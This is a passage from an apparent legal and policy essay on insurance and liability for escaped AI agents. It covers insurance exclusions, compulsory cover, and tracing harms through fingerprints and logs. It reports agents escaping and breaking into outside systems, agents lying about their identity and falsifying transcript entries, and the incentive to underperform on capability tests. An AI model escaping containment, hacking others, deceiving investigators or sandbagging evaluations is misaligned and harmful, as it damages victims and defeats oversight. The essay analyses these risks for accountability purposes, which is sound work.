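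The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code. This definition would include nearly any AI agent. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, uses the words "arising out of", which American courts often read broadly. If the food distributor's policy includes CG 40 47 and its escaped agent spoils $2 million of vaccines, the distributor probably has to pay the claim itself.

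By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to a report in The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). But insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. A lawyer interviewed for the same article expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but thought some would hold back for fear of losing customers or would charge extra for AI risk instead.

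The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November, Erin Kenneally, whose start-up sells risk data to insurers, said insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

Insurers are trying to avoid repeating their experience with hacking. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused large losses under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind, and Lloyd's of London later told its insurers to state expressly whether they covered such losses. Trout and colleagues defend AI exclusions because they remove a risk that nobody has priced, but they want insurers to sell separate cover for that risk. Without such cover, strict liability could make a deployer responsible for physical harm just as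 its insurer stops covering that harm.

### Cyber policies and attacks with no human attacker

The victim of an escape is in a better position, because cyber insurance covers many of the losses that tort law leaves out. A typical policy pays for lost business, investigation and the repair of computer systems, and most of Hugging Face's known losses were of this sort.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story about the summer's escapes, reports that most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. A break-in by another company's agent is such an event, even though no human planned the attack. QBE, a large insurer, said its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI.

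Insurance cover can be less clear when a company's own agent harms it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deleted PocketOS Software's live databases in April 2026. If an agent already has permission to enter a system, there may be no unauthorised access. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may not count a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

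*One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), published by AXA XL, another insurer, describes four ways AI could cause a loss: deepfake fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms an outsider, and an outage at an AI provider. It says each would involve different policies but does not say which. An escape could involve several of these policies at once, and each insurer might argue that another should pay.

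Insurance executives told Reuters that insurers were responding to the July incident mostly by clarifying the wording of existing policies, although some were discussing exclusions for a failure of one model that harms many organisations. Richard Ford of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, thought the attack on Hugging Face was important because it arose from a harmless task (Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*). His colleague William Altman said that a separate extortion campaign, run by an AI agent, was an early signal for pricing but "not yet a trend of losses".

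The liability rule still matters when the victim is insured. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the victim's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which lawyers call subrogation. If Hugging Face's insurer had paid for the clean-up, it could have tried to recover the money from OpenAI, with a larger legal budget than most victims have. But its claim would have been no stronger than Hugging Face's, so under a negligence rule it would still have had to prove that OpenAI was careless.

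### Dedicated AI cover

A few companies sell policies written for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found that sellers concentrate on different risks. Munich Re emphasises declining model performance, Armilla emphasises false output and wider AI liability, and Apollo covers some autonomous systems. Leung and colleagues stress that marketing material may overstate what the contract covers, so their results are an upper limit on the cover available.

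Policies written specifically for AI offer up to $50 million in coverage, according to Trout and colleagues. That is 25 times the cost of the spoiled vaccines, but only 0.025% of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example.

Trout and colleagues also recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures in the underlying model. This makes sense for insurers, since one flaw could affect all their customers. But it could leave deployers without cover when they most need it, because a rented agent that starts hacking during an innocent task may well have a faulty model. The exclusion would also lead to disputes over whether the model or the customer's settings caused the escape.

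Insurers have a reason to expand cover for AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that older business such as car insurance may shrink and that this cover could replace some of it. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they share data and agree on safety standards.

### What strict liability does to the premium

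An insurer can sell liability cover only if the policyholder might be liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a draft Californian report on AI policy, therefore objects to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a developer can't be liable to third parties, insurers also have no reason to inspect the sandbox meant to contain its agents.

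Strict liability would raise premiums, because insurers would have to pay for escapes from careful companies too. But it could make those premiums easier to calculate. For the careful developer in the warehouse example, the expected claim under strict liability is $400,000 a year, leaving aside legal costs. Under negligence, the insurer must also guess how often a jury would find the developer careless. If that rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the expected claim is between $40,000 and $240,000.

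Trout and colleagues argue that under strict liability for catastrophes, an insurer saves money mainly by making accidents less likely. Under negligence, it can also save money by helping its customer look careful, for example through thorough safety paperwork, which may cost less than a safer test environment.

### Compulsory cover that rises with capability

A developer with few assets may buy little insurance, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. Weil would therefore require insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. In a 2026 talk, he proposed that the required amount rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities (Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026).

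A regulator could use tests like RepliBench to set the amount of cover required. A model that can't break into computers or copy itself might need $50 million of cover, one that can do either might need $1 billion, and one that can do both might need more. Adding a dangerous capability would then raise the developer's insurance costs even if the model had not harmed anybody. The developer would also have a reason to make its model do badly on the test, so somebody independent would have to run it.

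Compulsory cover improves safety only if the premium reflects what the developer does. Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer, for example, could cut the yearly risk of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% by spending $200 million on safety instead of $10 million. Suppose the law makes it buy $35 billion of cover. If the insurer can measure the risk and charges exactly its expected cost, the premium falls from $350 million to $35 million when the developer spends the $200 million. The expected loss of the developer's own assets also falls, from $50 million to $5 million, so the extra spending is worthwhile. If the insurer can't tell the difference and charges the same premium either way, the developer goes back to spending $10 million.

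No insurer is close to offering $35 billion of AI coverage, so a requirement that large would currently work as a ban. An insurer may refuse to cover a test because it lacks data or capital, even when the test is worth its risk to society. It also has no reason to count the benefits to outsiders. These limits weaken a reply supporters could make, that if nobody will insure a test at any price, perhaps it shouldn't go ahead.

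Trout would limit the requirement to a few leading developers and to catastrophes, since a broader one could lead insurers to compete by selling cheap policies with few safety conditions. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own jointly, so that each developer has a financial interest in the others' safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would still bear the risk.

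### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the leading American example of compulsory cover for rare and enormous accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, so victims don't need to find out which supplier made a faulty part. Congress added a waiver of defences to the scheme in 1966.

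Each nuclear reactor site must have $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that is commercially available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million. If an accident does more damage than this policy covers, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

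With 95 reactors in the scheme, the second layer provides about $15 billion. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. Congress would decide whether to pay for any harm above the cap.

No accident has yet required payment from the second layer. The largest set of claims followed the Three Mile Island accident, for which the insurers paid about $71 million in compensation and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area.

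American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, and many may soon exclude AI too. Congress created replacement cover for nuclear accidents but has not done so for AI. A similar scheme could make the developer's insurer pay whether an agent escapes from a customer's account or during the developer's own tests. One policy held by the developer would then replace, for example, 1,000 deployers' policies against the same flaw. Deployers would have less reason to be careful, however, as they would under any rule that makes a single party pay.

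The pooled layer would be harder to copy because there are few leading AI developers. If five of them had to provide the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion after a rival's accident. This shared liability would give them a strong reason to watch one another, but it could bankrupt a smaller developer that had done nothing wrong.

### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that its liability cap excuses the nuclear industry from paying the full cost of its worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving taxpayers or the victims to bear over $42 billion. Reactor owners pay no premium for damage above the cap, so nuclear power looks cheaper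 than it is.

Supporters answer that victims get reliable compensation, probably faster than through an ordinary lawsuit. A company's assets also limit what it can pay, even if the law sets no cap. Victims of a company worth $3 billion are much better off with a scheme that guarantees $16.3 billion than with unlimited liability.

The same reply fails for the largest AI developers. Google could pay far more than $16.3 billion, so a cap at that level would spare it damages it could afford and weaken its reasons for preventing a larger disaster. A legislature could avoid this by copying the compulsory insurance and the pooled payments without the cap. A developer would then have to pay whatever the scheme didn't cover, until its assets ran out.

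### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers will act as private safety inspectors. Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where ordinary market pressure is weakest, in rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. A bad escape would be such a catastrophe. Developers competing for customers may also underestimate these risks, while an insurer that underestimates them loses money.

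The most impressive evidence comes from medicine. In the 1970s about 1 in 10,000 American patients died from anaesthesia. Insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled confidential claims, worked out what had gone wrong and promoted safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. By the 1990s the death rate was about 1 in 100,000. Trout and colleagues report that many people regard this work as a major cause of the fall, though medical equipment was improving at the same time.

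Nuclear operators did something similar after Three Mile Island. They set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for plants that did well. Serious incidents became much rarer. Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than anaesthesia does, because its accidents were few and potentially enormous. But government regulators were inspecting the plants too, so the improvement can't be attributed to insurance alone.

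Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent because it covers similar technology. Insurers kept their data to themselves and competed for customers by asking for little security. Trout and colleagues think stricter conditions could have spread basic protections, such as a second login check, before ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information from potential claimants. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on this history in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* to argue against relying on insurers to keep AI safe.

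Current insurers don't seem ready to insure this risk. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

The record suggests that a specialised insurer with its own engineers and a few large customers would work better than many general insurers competing on price. Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires it. Even then, the insurer would need to see a developer's tests and logs, and the developer may not want to share them with a company that its rivals partly own.

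### The loss data that would settle the question

Insurers could learn enough about ordinary escapes to price coverage fairly quickly. If 300 companies each ran agents for a year without an escape, and their risks were independent, an insurer could be 95% confident that a company's yearly chance of an escape was below about 1%. With 1,000 companies, collecting the same amount of experience would take less than four months.

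The calculation is very different for a flaw in a shared model, because a thousand customers of one model provide something closer to one observation than to a thousand. With three main suppliers, it would take a century to collect 300 independent years of experience, and by then the models would bear little resemblance to today's. Insurers can't tell from claims alone whether this risk is insurable, so they would have to rely on tests and near misses as well.

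The most useful database would record the model version, the task, the permissions, the cause and the full cost of each escape, including clean-up. It would also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, because insurers need the total to calculate how often escapes happen. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is a much lower rate than six in 1,000. If most escapes depended on individual customers' settings, ordinary insurance should work. If they clustered after the release of a particular model, insurers would need a pooled scheme or government support.

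Researchers could also check whether safety tests predict losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a method for turning records of what agents do, and of what their users stand to lose, into the figures an insurance contract needs. An insurer could test such a method by scoring its customers at the start of a year and comparing the scores with their claims at the end.

Developers hold most of this information and, as Ramakrishnan warns, fear of liability gives them a reason not to look for it. Trout and colleagues expect that governments will have to make companies disclose severe incidents, because no insurer could persuade a developer to voluntarily report a near miss that might damage its reputation. They suggest collecting reports in an anonymous database, as NASA does for aviation. Even in an anonymous database, reports of escapes would have to show which escapes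 involved the same model, so that insurers could tell whether the losses were independent.

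## Tracing a harm back to the agent and its source

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but must still prove who caused the harm. Hugging Face could not have proved this when it announced the July attack, because it did not know whose agents had broken in.

A full trace answers five questions:

- Which model was the agent running on?
- Which running copy of that model did the damage?
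- Whose account was the copy using?
- Who controlled the agent when it got loose?
- Did somebody later change the agent so much that the harm is really their doing?

A claim against a developer depends mainly on identifying the model and ruling out later changes. A claim against a deployer also requires identifying the copy, the account and the person in control. Small doubts about these five points add up. If investigators are 85% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that they are right about all five is only 44%.

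### What strict liability leaves to prove

Lawyers call the basic test of causation the but-for test. In a negligence case, it applies to the careless part of the defendant's conduct, so the owner of the vaccine warehouse would have to show that a missing precaution, such as the second network, would have stopped this particular agent. Under strict liability, the owner only has to show that the developer's agent turned off the cooling.

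Weil argues that strict liability has a further advantage because the claimant need not prove that the developer's negligence caused the harm. AI models are so opaque that a claimant may be able to show that a developer skipped a safety test but not that the test would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that judges already relax this requirement in negligence cases when it would defeat too many good claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. Nobody could prove that the normal dose would have been safe for her. Judge Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

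Ramakrishnan also notes that judges tend to accept weaker proof of causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. A claimant relying on strict liability may have no evidence of carelessness, so a judge might demand stronger proof of causation. This is a drawback of strict liability, though a legislature could reduce it by writing rules on proof into the statute.

### How investigators identified OpenAI's agents

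On July 16, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events from the attack and recognised that the attacker was an autonomous agent that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. But it could not tell whether the agent's model was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the breach to the agents on July 20 by comparing records. While investigating an alert about their own systems, OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents kept in a stranger's account on an outside storage service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

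The attribution is convincing because an unrelated attacker is very unlikely to have used the same credentials, server name and storage account. The attribution didn't depend on analysis of the model's behavior. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI on its own. The other leads would have pointed to innocent people, because the agents stored files in one stranger's account and launched part of the attack from another's cloud application.

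*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) reports Weil's observation that the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were absent. OpenAI had identified itself and publicly described how it had weakened the safeguards, and it could afford to pay. Someone running an open-weight model on a rented server might stay anonymous, disclose nothing, and be unable to pay.

Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts they checked, so records that an agent can't access are especially valuable.

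### Identifying the model

If no company comes forward, investigators may still be able to identify the model from its behaviour, much as a reader might recognise an author by their style.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services to attract AI agents that carry out attacks. A decoy offers something an attacker wants, such as login credentials. To get it, the agent has to name the model it runs on and write some text, such as a note explaining a system change. Software then compares short sequences of characters in that text with those in samples from known models.

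With 15 candidate models, the combined method identified the right one about 90% of the time. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and an agent running on Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names. But once the researchers discarded placeholders and names that agents often borrow, the first remaining name was correct in 89% of runs. When they told six models to hide their identity, the stated names were no longer useful, but the writing still helped identify the models.

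The strength of a match depends on how common the model is, as well as on the test's 90% success rate. This matters even in a civil case, where the claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, because a match to a rare model can be much less than 90% likely to be right. Suppose a rarely used model carried out 100 of 10,000 attacks. The test correctly identifies it in 90 of them. The test also gives the wrong model for 990 of the other 9,900 attacks, and if those errors are spread evenly over the 14 wrong answers available each time, about 71 of them are matches to the rare model. A match to that model is therefore right only 56% of the time.

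The method also labels each piece of writing with the closest match among known models, so it could mistake an unfamiliar or heavily altered model for somebody else's. It also requires the victim to have set up the decoys before the attack. Pasquini and colleagues mention a simpler system that recognises a model's family from the commands it types with 98% accuracy, but its developers tested it on only seven models in a single scenario.

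If investigators find an agent that is still running, they can test it to identify the model behind it. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) have the agent copy awkward strings of characters exactly into a software tool. Models split text differently, so they make different errors, and they also correct those errors differently. The method identified the right model 96% of the time after 50 strings and 65% of the time after one, even though the researchers had told the other models to pose as GPT-4o. However, the researchers tested only six candidate models and kept the software around the model the same. Someone trying to hide an agent's origin could change that software.

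A seized copy of the weights is better still, because investigators can compare it directly with the published originals of open-weight models. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes a way to compare models' internal activity that still works after further training, compression or merging with another model. Methods that compare the weights themselves are more fragile, because heavy retraining or pruning can change the weights substantially, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). Methods that rely only on a model's answers have a similar problem because the answers can change with the instructions and the set-up, as *Stemma* (2026) points out.

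A developer can also build a mark into a model before releasing it. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports that such a mark survived all 57 tests, which included later modifications and deliberate attacks. The method wrongly flagged none of three unmarked models, but three is too few to estimate its false alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged a third of unmarked models would still pass three checks about 30% of the time. Marks and fingerprints may also fail against a determined opponent. Nasery, Contente and colleagues found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) that whoever runs a model could defeat ten recent fingerprinting schemes.

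Fingerprints are more useful for narrowing a list of suspects than for proving a case. American federal judges consider a method's error rate when they decide whether an expert witness may rely on it, and nobody yet knows how often fingerprinting is wrong in real attacks by altered models.

### Finding the copy and the account

Two customers' copies of a model have the same weights, so a fingerprint can't distinguish between them. If 1,000 businesses rent the same agent, a victim needs the provider's logs. For example, if a hospital's records show an unusual command arriving at 3:14 a.m., the provider can search its logs for an agent that issued that command at that moment, and will probably find a single account.

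A harm can be traced to a particular agent only if the records distinguish that agent from others. At OpenAI, many agents shared a single login for the software service through which they escaped, so the login could not show which agent had done what. This did not matter for liability in July because OpenAI was running all the agents, but it would matter a great deal if they belonged to different customers.

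Agents running on rented servers leave other traces, including network addresses, cloud accounts and payments. In England, a claimant can ask for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1973 case, which makes a company innocently involved in wrongdoing reveal who was responsible. An American claimant can often sue an unnamed defendant and then demand the name from the cloud provider. Either procedure may identify only the owner of a stolen account.

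Tracing a harm to its source depends on how long companies keep their records. Suppose a self-propagating agent moves to a new host every month, and each host deletes its connection records after 90 days. Investigators who start six months after the escape can trace only about the last three moves, too few to reach the original deployer.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets an AI app speed up his home internet. The app starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection.

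Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every action by an AI agent to a responsible human, much as banks must check who their customers are. Under their proposal, agents would act through a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run, and each of the company's official actions would need a secure digital certificate. This would help with agents that a business knowingly uses. An escaped agent would not present its own certificate, or might use a stolen one. A hospital could at least refuse connections from agents without a certificate.

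Identifying the account holder does not always establish who controlled the agent when it escaped. A court also needs the instructions, permissions and network settings in force at that moment, and a record of who chose them. Anthropic's break-ins followed a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test machines, so a court might learn more from the contract and the messages between the two companies than from the agents' transcripts.

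### When somebody else intervenes

Even if a trace is perfect, the developer it leads to may be able to blame a later act by someone else. Lawyers call this an intervening act, and it can break the chain of causation if it is independent enough.

In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise on an island escaped while, according to the claim, their supervisors were asleep. They took one yacht and damaged another. The Home Office argued that it could not be responsible for what the boys chose to do. The House of Lords disagreed, and Lord Reid reasoned that a later human act does not break the chain of causation if it was very likely to happen. The theft was very likely because a boat was an obvious way off the island.

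American law takes a similar approach. Under the second *Restatement*, a criminal act does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a lawsuit over a man's death in the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory must take reasonable care to keep anthrax from thieves.

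These were negligence cases, so a strict liability statute would need its own rule on intervening acts. Otherwise, developers could use the intervening-act argument to bring the question of carelessness back into the case. A sensible rule would keep the developer liable despite the kinds of interference that make an escape dangerous, such as a stranger finding a loose copy and removing its safeguards.

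An open-weight developer can also argue that its release was not a but-for cause of the harm, because equally capable models were already free to download. This argument is serious when a criminal deliberately chooses a model for an attack, because the criminal could have chosen another. It is much weaker when an agent escapes and attacks on its own, because no one would have picked another model to carry out the attack.

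### When several developers could be responsible

Sometimes the evidence shows only that the agent came from one of a few companies. In the California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same quail, and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. The companion could not show whose gun it came from. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot, and since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury.

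The third *Restatement* allows this shift only if the claimant sues everyone who might have caused the harm and shows that each wrongfully exposed the claimant to the risk. Three developers who each published a model differ somewhat from the hunters, because two of the models may never have gone near the victim. To apply the rule to the developers, a court would have to treat publication itself as the wrongful exposure.

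*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with a much larger group of possible defendants. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell developed tumours as a young woman. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took. Sindell's claims included strict liability as well as negligence, which suggests that judges don't always require carelessness before relaxing the proof of causation.

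Market-share liability made sense for DES because the companies used the same formula, so each company's share of sales fairly measured the risk it had created. New York's highest court refused to apply the approach to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not identical and their makers sold them in ways that created different risks. A court would probably treat AI models the same way, since they differ in how well they hack and how often they disobey.

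The market would also be hard to define. Downloads are easy to count, but one download might sit unused while another runs on thousands of machines.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European directive

Article 9 of the EU's new product liability directive requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, as UK Human Rights Blog explains. Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

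Under Article 10, a court also presumes that the defect caused the harm if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. If the case is so technical that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

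Articles 9 and 10 of the directive would help most when the claimant knows whose agent it was but can't explain what went wrong inside it. They don't help to identify the agent. A victim can't use Article 9 against a developer without first making a plausible case that the developer's product was involved, and Article 10 does not shift the burden among several developers. Hugging Face could not have used either article in mid-July, even if the directive covered companies' claims.

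### An altered agent in a hospital

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, publish similar open-weight models. A small business sets up an agent that runs on one of these models, and the agent copies itself to a rented server. A stranger finds the copy, removes its safety training and tells it to make money. Months later, the copy breaks into a hospital's systems and does $10 million of damage. Assume that a statute makes developers strictly liable for all the damage done by escaped copies of their models.

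The hospital has only its own logs. Experts used them to estimate a 45% chance that the model came from A, a 35% chance that it came from B and a 20% chance that it came from C. C's model accounts for 50% of downloads, B's for 30% and A's for 20%.

| Legal tool | What the hospital recovers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | Nothing | No developer is more than 50% likely to be the source |
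| Burden shifting, as in *Summers* | $10 million from any of the three | The hospital must sue all three and rule out any other model |
| Market share, as in *Sindell* | $2 million from A, $3 million from B and $5 million from C | C pays the most although it is the least likely source |
| Articles 9 and 10 | Nothing for the hospital, though an injured patient could claim | The patient must still show whose model it was |

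Ordinary proof can produce harsh results. If better logs raised the probability that A was responsible from 45% to 51%, A would go from paying nothing to paying the full $10 million. A court could instead divide the loss according to the probabilities, so that A paid $4.5 million, B $3.5 million and C $2 million. This would fit the evidence better than dividing it by download figures, but it would go well beyond *Sindell*, and two of the three companies would still pay for harm they had not caused.

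If B is abroad and out of the court's reach, burden shifting may fail because the hospital can't sue everyone who might be responsible. Under market-share liability, the hospital could still recover $7 million from A and C. The California Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that each company owes only its own share, so the hospital would bear the other $3 million.

Now suppose that the cloud provider saved the rented server's disk before shutting it down. Investigators compare the altered weights with the three published models and find that the copy almost certainly came from A, so the hospital no longer needs burden shifting or market shares. The stranger's changes could defeat some kinds of comparison, though. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by how they refuse harmful requests. That fingerprint survives ordinary retraining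 and compression but is vulnerable when somebody strips out the safety training, as the stranger did.

A would then argue that the stranger broke the chain of causation. The hospital has a good answer if the stranger only removed the safeguards and told the agent to make money, because people do this to open-weight models so often that A must have expected it. A's argument is much stronger if the stranger told the agent to attack the hospital. A patient suing under the directive would face a similar dispute. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably arose after it released the product, and a stranger who substantially modifies a product for business purposes can count as its manufacturer. The patient would also have to overcome the directive's exclusion of non-commercial open-source software.

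The disk might also lead investigators to the small business that first ran the agent. But if the agent had passed through several servers and the earlier hosts had deleted their records, investigators might never find the business.

### If companies keep no logs

A strictly liable developer can have a strong incentive to keep few logs, or to publish the weights and keep none. Suppose its agents do $10 million of harm a year, and victims can trace 80% of it if the developer keeps good logs but only 20% if it doesn't. Not keeping good logs would cut the developer's damages from $8 million to $2 million a year.

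Courts could respond by presuming the worst about a party that has no records. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them at the trial, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Courts could likewise presume against any developer without logs whenever other evidence put it on a shortlist of possible sources. If this happened for 90% of the harm its agents did, the developer would owe $9 million instead of $2 million, and it would also have to pay for some escapes by other companies' agents. Keeping the logs would then be cheaper.

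Existing American law does not go that far. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. The duty to preserve records normally begins when a company should expect a lawsuit, and a developer that never recorded its agents' actions has no record of them to preserve.

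*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites, is a more useful precedent. A father and son drowned in a motel pool with no witnesses. The motel had neither a lifeguard nor a warning sign, though the law required one or the other. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have said what happened. Logs could likewise show what an AI agent did. If a statute required them, a court could make a developer that failed to keep them prove that its agent was not responsible.

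A presumption based on missing logs doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer never sees how others use their copies. Making the developer pay for missing logs would amount to penalizing it for publishing the model. A legislature could instead require the developer to build in a mark that identifies the model, and presume against a developer that left it out.

Keeping detailed logs of what customers' agents do also creates risks. The logs would contain a lot of private and commercial information, and a thief could use any passwords in them. A developer could reduce these risks by keeping the full logs for a short time and a bare record of accounts, times and connections for longer.

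### Records that would make tracing workable

Most of the useful records already exist somewhere, but different companies hold them and delete them at different times. The most valuable would be:

- **From whoever runs the model:** the model version, account, task, permissions and outgoing connections for every run, with a separate identifier for each agent, on a system that the agents can't alter.
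- **From cloud providers:** the customer's verified identity, payment details and connection records for at least a year, and a copy of the disk before anyone wipes a server that an escaped agent has used.
- **From developers of open-weight models:** a reference copy of each version and the means of detecting any built-in mark, which an independent body would hold.
- **From victims:** the original logs and any files the agent left behind, with accurate times, so that investigators can match them with other companies' records.

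Companies also need a way to compare these records quickly. In July, the connection depended on OpenAI contacting Hugging Face about some stolen credentials. An independent body could collect server names, account names and coded versions of stolen credentials from a victim, and have every large developer and cloud provider check them against its own records within a few days. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes a tool that can link attacks on different agents inside one organisation if their traffic passes through a shared monitoring point. A search across companies would be harder because they don't share such a point.

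Researchers could test these tracing methods by staging escapes on test networks. They would include altered models and models the investigators had never seen, and give the investigators only the records a real victim would have. Judges could then decide how much weight to give this kind of evidence based on how often the investigators named the right developer and how often they confidently named the wrong one.
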